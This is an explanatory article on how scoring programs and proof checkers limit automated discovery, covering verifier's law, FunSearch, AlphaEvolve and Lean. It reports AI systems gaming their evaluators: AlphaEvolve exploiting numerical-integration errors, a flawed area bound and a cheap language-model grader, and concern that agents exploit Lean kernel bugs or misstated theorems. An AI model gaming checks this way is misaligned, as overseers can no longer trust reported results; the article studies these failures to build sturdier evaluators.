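# Evaluator availability as the limit on automated scientific discovery, and what it means for interpretability research

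## What is an evaluator, and why might it limit automated discovery?

Automated discovery is the use of computer programs to find new results, such as a proof, a faster algorithm or a molecule with a useful property. Many of these programs run a loop with two parts. A *proposer*, today usually a large language model, generates candidate answers. An *evaluator* is any procedure that scores how good each candidate is, and the system uses the scores to choose which candidates to keep, vary or throw away. An evaluator that returns only pass or fail is a *verifier*.

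Language models can now produce huge numbers of candidates, which shifts attention to how those candidates are scored. The thesis is that, given a capable proposer, progress is fastest where a program can score candidates quickly and reliably. It is slow where scoring one candidate takes a year of laboratory work, or a panel of experts who may not agree. If this is right, the supply of good evaluators strongly affects which fields research agents (AI systems that propose ideas, run experiments and interpret the results) will change first. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, is an interesting case because only some of its questions have a numerical measure of success.

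### Factoring as a small example

Suppose we want to find two smaller whole numbers that multiply to give 8,633. The simplest proposer lists the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on), and the evaluator divides 8,633 by each. The first 23 primes leave a remainder, but the 24th, 89, divides it exactly. The answer is 89 × 97, which anyone can check with one multiplication.

The gap between the work of finding factors and the work of checking them becomes much wider with larger numbers. RSA-896 is a 270-digit number from a set of challenges that cryptographers use to gauge the security of RSA encryption, which relies on factoring being hard. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, lists its two prime factors, which were found with Anthropic's model Claude on 19 September 2026. The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years of computing, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). A laptop can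 check the result in a tiny fraction of a second. A reader can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, 919 × 489 is 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391.

The gap between the effort of factoring a number and the effort of checking the factors also widens as the numbers grow. Cook (2026), in *New RSA number factored*, estimated that breaking a 2048-bit RSA key, the minimum size now recommended, would take roughly 10^10 times the effort of factoring RSA-260, an 862-bit number that was factored earlier the same month. Checking the answer by schoolbook multiplication would take about six times as much work as it did for RSA-260.

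A perfect verifier does not by itself make a problem easy to search. In the factoring example, dividing 8,633 by 83 leaves a remainder of only 1, but a small remainder does not indicate that a factor is nearby. Because a wrong guess gives no hint about where to guess next, *hill-climbing* (repeatedly changing a candidate and keeping the changes that raise its score) does not work. Serious factoring software relies on number theory instead.

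### The asymmetry in complexity theory

Computer scientists define the difference between solving and checking precisely. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The class NP contains the problems for which a program can check the evidence for a "yes" answer in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. Whether every problem in NP is also in P has been an open question since 1971.

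Filling in a Sudoku grid can be painstaking, but checking a full one takes seconds. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, use this common example to introduce the question of whether P equals NP. They report that most computer scientists believe it does not, which would mean that for some problems finding an answer is much harder than checking one. The question was still open in early December 2026, but a closely related one had just been settled. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP, two algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that complexity theorists had regarded that problem as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

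Mathematical proofs have the same asymmetry. In 2026, an OpenAI model proved that Landau–Siegel zeros, a hypothetical obstacle in the theory of prime numbers, do not exist, which mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. The proof ran to eight pages, Ben Green at Oxford cut it to five, and an expert can check the shorter version in a few hours, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026).

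Complexity theory lends the thesis some support, but less than the analogy suggests. P and NP describe how effort grows with problem size across all instances, including the worst ones, whereas a discovery system usually faces one instance, often with a good deal of structure to exploit. Romera-Paredes (2024), in *FunSearch*, a talk on the Google DeepMind system of that name, accordingly spoke of solving NP problems "in practice", meaning those where checking is fast, finding is hard and a short program can express a good solution. A more serious limit is that NP assumes a fast check exists. Basu and Sabin extend the asymmetry between checking and finding to the search for new drugs, but nobody has a program that can certify that a molecule will cure a patient safely, so checking that requires a clinical trial.

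### Verifier's law

In machine learning, the idea is associated with the AI researcher Jason Wei, whose *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) sorts tasks by how the work of checking a solution compares with the work of finding one. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly tell whether the site works. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Other tasks take longer to check than to propose a solution for. Someone can propose in one sentence that people should eat only bison and broccoli, but learning whether the diet benefits a population takes years. Wei puts many scientific hypotheses in this last group, which is a problem for automating science by guessing and checking.

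Preparation can make a hard-to-check task easy to check. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a thorough set of test cases lets people find out whether a program works without reading it line by line. But this preparation takes work, and nobody can write an answer key for a problem that hasn't been solved.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Verifiability here means five things:

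1. People agree about what counts as a good solution.
2. Checking one solution takes no more than seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The result of the check correlates as tightly as possible with the real quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions to the same problem by how good they are, beyond sorting right from wrong.

The reasoning behind the list is that a neural network learns through a very large number of small adjustments. A task that meets the conditions allows many informative adjustments in little time. Wei notes that when the fifth condition fails, averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples still gives a graded score. This works for a set of exam questions but not for a single open conjecture, which doesn't provide multiple examples to average.

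Wei's evidence for the law is weaker than the word "law" implies. Most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify, and AI had solved most of them by the time of the essay. But Wei also observes that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would probably not have become popular. If there are almost no hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison, we can't tell whether verifiability made the difference. The law also depends heavily on what counts as "solvable". Breaking a 2048-bit RSA key meets the first four conditions about as well as any task could, but nobody has done it. A defender of the law can reply that the fifth condition fails, or that the task is not solvable in the relevant sense. The law is more useful as a claim that, among tasks where the proposer has some chance of success, those with good evaluators will be solved first.

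Wei extends the point from training to discovery with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that the essay calls a clever form of guess-and-check. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons. In ordinary machine learning, a system that does well only on the problem it practised on is considered a failure. That hardly matters here, because the goal is to solve that one problem.

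### What makes one evaluator better than another

Wei's fourth condition, low noise, combines several properties that an evaluator can have separately, and the differences matter once a search starts optimizing against the evaluator. As a deliberately bad example, suppose that somebody tests proposed factors of RSA-896 by checking only the last three digits of their product to save time.

The *cost and speed* of evaluating each candidate determine how many candidates a search can try. The three-digit test is excellent on both measures, while a dietary trial is very poor.

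A *false positive* is a wrong or worthless candidate that the evaluator accepts, and a *false negative* is a good one that it rejects. Full multiplication makes neither error. The three-digit test never rejects the true factors, but it accepts about one in 400 randomly chosen pairs of large primes. For most searches false positives are the worse problem, because good candidates are rare. If one candidate in a million is good and the evaluator wrongly accepts one in a thousand, the search returns about a thousand bad candidates for each good one. People who build checkers for automated theorem provers have the same priority. *Trusting the Verifier*, a set of slides from the TPTP project, which maintains test problems for such provers, ranks catching every fault above raising no false alarms.

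*Noise* is the variation in the score when an evaluator scores the same candidate twice. Averaging repeated measurements reduces noise but takes more resources.

An evaluator's signal may be *graded* or *pass/fail*. Romera-Paredes gives an example of a graded one, the search for large cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points in a certain kind of grid, with no three on a line. A program can test exactly whether a candidate obeys this rule and then count its points. Because a set of 500 points is better than one of 490, a search can improve its candidates step by step. It can't do this when looking for the factors of 8,633, because that test is pass/fail and a wrong guess doesn't show how close it was.

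*Validity* is how closely a high score tracks what people actually want. It is separate from noise, since an evaluator can return the same wrong answer every time. Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof, is about as repeatable as an evaluator gets. But Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, points out that a person or program may translate a theorem into Lean incorrectly, and Lean will then verify a different theorem from the one intended. Validity is the main worry wherever the evaluator measures a *proxy*, a quantity used in place of the real goal because the goal is hard to measure.

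The last property is *resistance to exploitation*. The three-digit test errs once in 400 tries on random primes, but every time against a proposer that has learned how the test works. Because 3 × 797 is 2,391, which ends in 391, the test accepts 3 and 797 as the factors of a 270-digit number. *Evaluator exploitation*, or reward hacking, means raising the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. An error rate measured on ordinary candidates can therefore be a poor guide to the error rate on candidates found by a strong search.

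### Training, search and acceptance

An evaluator can do its work at three points in the life of a discovery, and the demands on it are different at each.

During *training*, the evaluator scores a model's attempts at practice problems, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The practice problems don't have to be unsolved. *rethinking verifiability*, an essay on a personal site, distinguishes a problem that comes with a way to check answers, such as a coding task with test cases, from a collection of related problems with known answers, such as old competition questions. Either can be used for training.

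During *search*, the evaluator has to check attempts against the problem itself, because an open question has no answer key. The proposer may stay unchanged. Romera-Paredes reports that FunSearch computed no gradients, which means that the language model learned nothing from the scores. The system used them only to pick which programs to vary next. Since a search may call its evaluator many thousands of times, it is important that each call takes little time and compute, and any weakness in the evaluator has many chances to show.

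*Acceptance* is the final decision about whether a finished result is correct and worth having. With only one candidate to judge, evaluation can take a lot of time and resources. It can also be unclear what acceptance should require. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results, including a proof of the unique games conjecture, a central claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The proof came with a Lean certificate, but Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost none of the proofs in the batch seemed to have been understood by any human yet. Gasarch expects that people will eventually read the proofs, repair them where necessary and write more enlightening versions, but that this will take time.

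Acceptance is most informative when it uses a different test from the one that guided the search. A candidate chosen because it scored well on a dataset will score well on that dataset again. Researchers therefore keep *held-out data*, which is test data not used in the search or in choosing candidates.

A field may have an evaluator for one of these jobs but not for another. In medicine, clinical trials are a trusted evaluator for acceptance, but they are far too slow to guide a search through millions of molecules.

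### What interpretability researchers propose and measure

Interpretability should suit automation well, except that its candidates are often hard to evaluate. Because a model is a computer program, a researcher with access to it can read every number inside it, change any of them and run it again within seconds, which no biologist can do with a brain. But a candidate in this field is usually a claim about what the numbers mean or what some part of the network does, and there is often no *ground truth*, meaning a correct answer known independently of the method being tested.

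The raw material is *activations*, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that researchers still use because it is small, represents each word or piece of a word as a list of 768 numbers, and each of its 12 layers updates that list. Activations change with every input, while the model's weights stay fixed after training.

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a model's activations and predicts a property of the text or of the model's state. A researcher might collect activations from a thousand true statements, such as "Paris is in France", and a thousand false ones, and train a probe to tell them apart. Its accuracy on held-out statements is a repeatable score that takes little compute to obtain. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

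Individual activations rarely have one clear meaning. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few directions, out of the thousands or millions it has learned, called *features*. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that became active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. A program can measure how accurately an SAE reconstructs the original activations, but that measurement doesn't establish whether "Golden Gate Bridge" is the right name for a feature.

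A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". In 2022 researchers traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer the output away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name. *Faithfulness* is how well a circuit, or any other explanation, accounts for what the model computes.

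Researchers test a claim of that kind with an *intervention*, in which they change an activation or a component and see how the output changes. They might run the model on the sentence about Mary and John but give one attention head the activations it had on a sentence with other names. If the model's preference for "Mary" drops sharply, that head matters to the behaviour, which no probe could establish. *Steering* is an intervention meant to push behaviour in a chosen direction. When the Anthropic researchers held the bridge feature far above its normal maximum, Claude brought the Golden Gate Bridge into answers on unrelated subjects and told a user who asked about its physical form that it was the bridge.

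## How did FunSearch and AlphaEvolve turn a scoring program into discoveries?

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, produced new mathematical results using a language model that often wrote wrong or useless code. This worked because a scoring program ran every attempt and discarded the failures. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes the system and its best-known result, the largest cap set then known in eight dimensions.

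### Checking a cap set

A cap set is a set of vectors, here lists of *n* numbers that are each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three vectors lie on a line. For *n* = 2, the nine possible vectors form a 3 × 3 grid, and a line that leaves one edge of the grid continues from the opposite edge. Three distinct vectors lie on a line exactly when their numbers in every position add up to a multiple of 3.

The vectors (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set because no three of them sum to zero modulo 3. The four possible sums of three vectors are (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2). Adding (2,2) to the set makes the evaluator reject it, because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) sum to (3,3), which is zero modulo 3. Adding any of the other four unused vectors also creates three vectors that sum to zero. No cap set in two dimensions has more than four members.

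In eight dimensions there are 6,561 vectors, but checking a set is hardly any harder. Any two vectors determine the third one that would complete a line, so to check a set of 512, a program looks up whether that third vector is also in the set for each of the 130,816 pairs. This takes a fraction of a second. Finding a large cap set is much harder. There are around 3^1,600 candidate sets in eight dimensions, and mathematicians know the exact maximum size only up to dimension six.

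### The FunSearch loop

In FunSearch, people write most of a program, the *skeleton*, and leave one function for the language model to fill in. For cap sets, the model writes a function named "priority" that gives every vector a number, rather than listing the vectors in the set. The skeleton is a greedy procedure that starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority vector that doesn't complete a line. Any priority function that runs properly therefore produces a valid cap set, and its score is the size of that set.

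The search begins with a trivial function that gives every vector the same priority. If the skeleton breaks ties by taking vectors in numerical order, it collects exactly the vectors that contain only 0s and 1s. That set has four vectors in two dimensions, which is the best possible answer, but only 2^8 = 256 in eight dimensions, about half the record at the time, 496.

To find a better priority function, FunSearch builds a prompt from two earlier ones. It labels the lower-scoring one version 0 and the higher-scoring one version 1, and ends the prompt with only the header of version 2. Codey, a language model for code, writes the body. An evaluator then runs the new function inside the skeleton, with limits on time and memory. It discards functions that exceed the limits or produce invalid output. It scores the others on each input of interest, such as each dimension, and combines the scores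 into one.

The surviving programs go into a store. If the system always built on the current best program, the store would soon fill with near-copies of it, and the search would get stuck. FunSearch therefore divides the store into *islands*, populations that evolve separately. Every four hours it wipes the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each of them with a top program from a surviving island. Within an island, it groups together programs that have the same scores on every input and picks group *i* with probability

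P_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T),

where s_i is the group's score. A group whose score is higher by T is about 2.7 times as likely to supply the next example. T shrinks as the island fills up, which makes the choice stricter, and then jumps back to its starting value. Within a group, the system favours shorter programs.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues drew about a million samples from the model, typically with 15 samplers feeding 150 evaluators on ordinary CPUs. In dimension eight, four of 140 runs found a cap set of size 512. The function that built it was short enough to read, and the researchers simplified it by hand into an explicit description of the set.

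Reading the code also helped with a related problem, the *capacity*, which measures how fast the largest cap set grows with each added dimension. One evolved program raised the proven lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically, restricted the search to symmetric solutions, and reached 2.2202. The best upper bound is 2.756, which still leaves a wide range of possible values.

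### Bin packing and the three conditions

FunSearch also worked on a more practical problem, online bin packing. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program has to put each into a bin of fixed capacity before the next one arrives. A common rule, *best fit*, chooses the fullest bin that still has room for the item. FunSearch evolved a rule that chooses a tight bin only when the item fills it almost exactly, and otherwise leaves a larger gap that a later item can use. On simulated loads of 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and the evolved rule used 0.03% more.

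The evaluator is weaker here than it is for cap sets. Once a cap set of size 512 has been checked, it needs no further evidence, but a rule's good score on some streams of items only suggests that it will do well on others. So the researchers also tested the rules on held-out benchmark problems, some with many more items than the search had used. The rules' advantage over best fit grew with problem size, from half a percentage point on the smallest benchmark to about two and a half on the largest.

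According to Romera-Paredes and colleagues, FunSearch works best on problems that meet three conditions:

1. There is an efficient evaluator.
2. The score is graded, so that it shows how much a candidate has improved.
3. People can write a skeleton that isolates the part to evolve.

The FunSearch paper excludes theorem proving from the problems its method suits, because there was no clear way to make the score rich enough. A proof checker rejects an almost correct proof and a page of nonsense alike. The paper contrasts this with MAX-SAT, the task of satisfying as many logical conditions from a list as possible, where a program can count how many are satisfied. The proofs that language models produced in 2026 show that this was a limit of FunSearch's method, not of theorem proving itself.

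### What AlphaEvolve added

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes FunSearch's successor at Google DeepMind, which keeps FunSearch's loop but relaxes most of its restrictions. FunSearch evolved one Python function of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve edits whole files, up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language. It uses stronger models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro, which can also use background material such as research papers. It needs thousands of samples, where FunSearch needed millions.

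AlphaEvolve needs fewer candidate programs than FunSearch, so it can use more computing time to evaluate each one. FunSearch required an evaluation to finish within about 20 minutes on one processor, while AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing on a single candidate, spread over many machines. To avoid wasting this time on bad programs, AlphaEvolve runs each new program on small, easy tests first and moves only those that do well on to harder ones.

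AlphaEvolve can also optimize several scores at once. Novikov and colleagues found that this often helped even when they cared about only one score. They guess that programs that excel on different measures are built differently, and so give the language model more varied examples.

For most of the mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for an object rather than construct it directly. Each program starts from the best object found so far and has a fixed time, say 1,000 seconds, to improve on it. Its score is the quality of the best object it finds. One slow call to a language model can then lead to millions of fast evaluations. The search method can also change during the run, with early programs making large improvements and later ones fine-tuning.

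### AlphaEvolve's results and what became of them

The most famous result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which needs 48 multiplications of individual numbers and works for complex numbers. The schoolbook method needs 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49. Other methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they either worked only in arithmetic modulo 2 or did not extend to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve improved the best known count for 14 matrix sizes in all.

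Counting only multiplications would have given a coarse score, because a program that nearly reaches 48 still gets 49. The evaluator therefore ran each program from several random starting points and recorded how often it reached its lowest count. It also rounded the entries of each solution to the nearest integer or half-integer, so that an approximate solution would not be accepted as an exact one.

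Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems that ask for a mathematical object with some extreme property. It matched the best known object on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. One success was on the *kissing number* in 11 dimensions, the maximum number of unit spheres that can touch a central unit sphere without overlapping. The best known arrangement had 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593. In an outside review, the computer scientist Ernest Davis counted thirteen mathematical problems besides matrix multiplication on which AlphaEvolve had succeeded, compared with four for FunSearch.

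Several of these records lasted less than a year. AlphaEvolve itself broke some of them in a larger study by Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. The system in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) broke another. It keeps training its language model while it works on the problem.

| Problem | Before | AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | Later result | Source of later result |
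|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.5098 | 1.5053 | 1.50286 | *Learning to Discover at Test Time* |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.88922 | 0.8962 | 0.961 | Georgiev and colleagues |
| Sums and differences of finite sets (higher is better) | 1.14465 | 1.1584 | 1.173077 | Mathematicians using more traditional methods |
| Total radius of 26 circles in a unit square (higher is better) | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.635983 | Georgiev and colleagues |

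On the problem in the second row, a quick AlphaEvolve experiment reached 0.8962. Two mathematicians, Boyer and Li, then independently reached 0.901564 with gradient-based optimization. After seeing this result, Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve run for longer. It also found gradient-based methods, and eventually reached 0.961.

Other groups have reached similar scores with much simpler methods. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) tested simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems and found them competitive. *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (2026) used off-the-shelf optimization software to pack 32 circles in a square, raising the sum of the radii from AlphaEvolve's original 2.93794 to 2.93957. AlphaEvolve's later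 runs reached the same value to five decimals. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records, for packings of between 101 and 114 circles, at a total cost of $28.

Once a problem has a public definition and an exact score, very different proposers can reach much the same scores. This fits the thesis that the evaluator matters most, but it also suggests that some of these problems were not very hard and had mainly lacked attention. Georgiev and colleagues come close to this view. They think AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics but would have taken too much time to find, and that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insight.

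AlphaEvolve's engineering results are harder for outsiders to reproduce, but Google had good ways to check them. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The search scored candidate rules in a simulator built from past workloads. The researchers then tested the best one on recent workloads that the search had not used, and measurements after deployment agreed with the simulator. AlphaEvolve also found an average speedup of 23% for a matrix-multiplication routine used to train Gemini, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. In a third project, it sped up a version of the attention calculation, a central step in language models, by 32%. During that search, the evaluator compared each candidate's output with the original program's on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final code was correct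 for all possible inputs.

Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that someone must be able to write a program that scores the candidates. This rules out tasks that need manual experiments, including much of natural science. Some interpretability work is still possible, since researchers have used AlphaEvolve to design probes.

### Sixty-seven problems

The study by Georgiev, the mathematician Terence Tao and colleagues is the best evidence on where this kind of search works, because it reports failures as well as successes. The researchers gave AlphaEvolve 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. It did best where the score was smooth, meaning that a small improvement in the candidate produced a small improvement in the score.

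One of the problems asks whether seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius can all touch one another. The researchers measured how far the distance between each pair of axes was from the cylinders' diameter, and added up the squares of these errors. Unlike a count of touching pairs, this score improves as the cylinders get closer to touching. Using it, AlphaEvolve took two hours to find seven cylinders with a total error of around 10^-23, small enough that mathematicians could use known techniques to prove that an exact solution exists nearby. With eight cylinders, the error never fell below 0.003.

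The result for eight suggests, but doesn't prove, that no such arrangement exists. An evaluator that scores objects can confirm that a good one exists, but it gives no information about objects the search never tried. For the same reason, AlphaEvolve could raise the lower bound on the kissing number in 11 dimensions to 593 but couldn't lower the upper bound of 868. The researchers also looked for counterexamples to several well-known conjectures and found none, which leaves those conjectures open.

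AlphaEvolve fell short on some problems even though good scoring was available. In the Erdős discrepancy problem, the task is to write a long sequence of +1s and −1s. For every *d*, the running total of every *d*th term, starting at position *d*, must stay between −2 and 2. A program can check this rule quickly and exactly, and the score also gave partial credit for the next term. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms. AlphaEvolve got to about 200 before progress slowed, and to 380 after the researchers suggested a type of sequence to try. On another problem, about sums and differences of sets of integers, a known construction based on a high-dimensional shape gives a bound of 1.2715, but AlphaEvolve stopped at about 1.21.

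Human advice made a large difference throughout. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve found much better constructions as soon as it was told that a construction of a certain size was possible, and it later found ones of that size. Subject experts always got better results with it than other users did.

Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, but getting the evaluator right can take much longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve on mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions.

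### When the score was wrong

In the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues attempted, AlphaEvolve exploited errors in the scoring program. The task was to find a function with certain properties, and the program estimated areas under curves numerically. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and every time it ended up with a highly irregular one for which errors in the estimate produced an impossibly high score.

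A program might estimate the area under a curve from its height at a hundred evenly spaced points. A curve with a tall, narrow spike at each of those points would then get an enormous estimate, even though its true area is almost zero. A person would be unlikely to propose such a curve, but a search that keeps whatever scores well will tend to find it. To avoid similar problems, the researchers allowed only step functions with steps of fixed width, whose areas a program can compute exactly.

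In a second case, a reasonable-looking shortcut in the evaluator failed. The problem was to find how few triangles a network can contain, given the fraction of its possible connections that are present. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 networks. The evaluator plotted each network's triangle density against its connection density, joined neighbouring points with straight lines, and rewarded a small area underneath. But the true minimum is a curve that bulges upwards between certain points, so a straight line can pass below it, through combinations that no network can have. AlphaEvolve placed its points to cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and its score was better than the theoretical optimum.

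The new evaluator replaced the straight lines with provable bounds. Removing connections never adds triangles, and adding connections raises the triangle density at no more than a known rate. The evaluator therefore drew a horizontal line to the left from each point and a line of slope 3 to the right, then measured the area below all of these lines. This closed the loophole because the measured area can never be smaller than the true one, and AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve.

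The researchers spotted this error quickly because the answer was already known. On an open problem, a score slightly better than the record could be a discovery or a bug, and telling which requires a more exact check. For one problem in Fourier analysis, the team compared a fast evaluator, which used ordinary computer arithmetic and sometimes let errors through, with a slower one that used exact fractions.

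They blocked other loopholes in advance. Two nearly parallel cylinders might seem to touch extremely far away, where numerical errors are large, so the evaluator accepted only contacts inside a box of fixed size. In some experiments the evaluator relied on answers from a cheap language model, and AlphaEvolve exploited that model's mistakes too. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, advises calculating scores with ordinary code rather than a language model.

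An exact evaluator can also measure the wrong thing. In one problem, the goal is to find sets of numbers, in arithmetic modulo a prime, that have few distinct sums and few distinct products. Mathematicians care about what happens as the sets grow without limit, but a program can only score sets of particular sizes. For primes around a billion, AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better than the standard construction. Georgiev and colleagues traced the advantage to the modest size of the sets and concluded that it would become negligible for very large ones.

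The mathematicians needed a proof to get a result that holds at every size. A *Kakeya set* is a set of points, again in arithmetic modulo a prime, that contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. AlphaEvolve wrote a general recipe for building such sets, and the evaluator scored it on many primes. In three dimensions, the recipe gave slightly smaller sets than the best known construction. A second Google system, Deep Think, derived a formula for their size and proved it, and a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof and there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so the mathematicians checked the argument by hand.

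## What does a proof checker settle, and what does it leave open?

AlphaEvolve's scoring programs could test a construction only at particular sizes, whereas a proof covers every size. A *proof assistant* is a program that checks proofs mechanically. The user must write the theorem and its proof in a formal language. Lean, which appeared in 2013, is the proof assistant mathematicians have adopted most widely. Proof assistants are appealing because no researcher can personally verify every result, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

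### How Lean checks a proof

Lean defines addition of natural numbers by two rules: *n* + 0 is *n*, and *n* + (*m* + 1) is (*n* + *m*) + 1. The first rule has the zero on the right, so proving that 0 + *n* = *n* for every natural number *n* needs induction. When *n* is 0, the first rule gives 0 + 0 = 0. If 0 + *m* = *m* for some *m*, the second rule turns 0 + (*m* + 1) into (0 + *m*) + 1, which is *m* + 1.

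A person writing a proof in Lean can use short commands called *tactics*, such as "induction". Lean expands them into a complete proof, in which every step follows from a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem. A small program called the *kernel* then checks each step. If a proof by induction on *n* leaves out the case where *n* is 0, the kernel rejects it.

*Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), describes this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. Only the kernel has to be correct, because it will reject a bad proof from a faulty tactic or a language model.

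The kernel can have bugs too, and in 2026 AI models became very good at finding them. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of newly found bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent would exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being told to.

Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean comes with four besides the official one. One of them, con-leche, can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in about 100 seconds. It also has a mathematical proof that whatever it accepts is consistent, as long as the set theory behind that proof is.

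The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, which raises the question of what checks the kernel. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) lists this regress as one of three fundamental objections to automated proof. In practice it is the weakest of the three, because a false proof would now have to get past several kernels written by different people in different programming languages.

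False positives from the kernel are therefore extremely rare, but it returns only pass or fail, which is why the FunSearch paper excluded theorem proving. When a proof fails, Lean reports where the error is and what remains to be proved. This helps with repairs but doesn't show how hard the missing step is, and that step could take a minute or contain all of the problem's difficulty.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

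The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to judge whether that statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ* for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but the error is easy to miss. A one-line proof of the statement's negation would pass the kernel, and someone could then announce that Fermat's Last Theorem had been disproved.

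A different mistake in the formal statement can make a hard problem trivial. Goldbach's conjecture, a long-open problem, is that every even number *n* above 2 is the sum of two primes, *p* and *q*. Suppose someone writes the condition as *n* − *p* − *q* = 0. On paper this is equivalent to *n* = *p* + *q*, but subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 11 is 0. For *n* = 10, the primes 7 and 11 would then qualify. Any prime larger than *n* would work as *q*, so the proof would take only a few lines. Every kernel would correctly accept it, because the theorem as written is true, but that theorem is not Goldbach's conjecture.

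Definitions can mislead in the same way. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives a two-line file that redefines addition as multiplication and proves that 1 + 0 = 0. Lean's standard checking tools accept it. Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, tested seven small files, most of them deliberately misleading. Every kernel accepted three of the tricks, and only a reader who looked at the statement and its definitions could catch them.

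How much a person has to read depends on the statement and its definitions, and hardly at all on the length of the proof. Xena reports that a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of new code because Mathlib lacked the necessary definitions. The company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Xena reports not having met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the *sporadic* groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

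The best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom proved it. A mistake in the definition of one group would probably make the list wrong and the theorem false, so no proof would exist. This reasoning doesn't rule out mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove, like the one in the Goldbach example.

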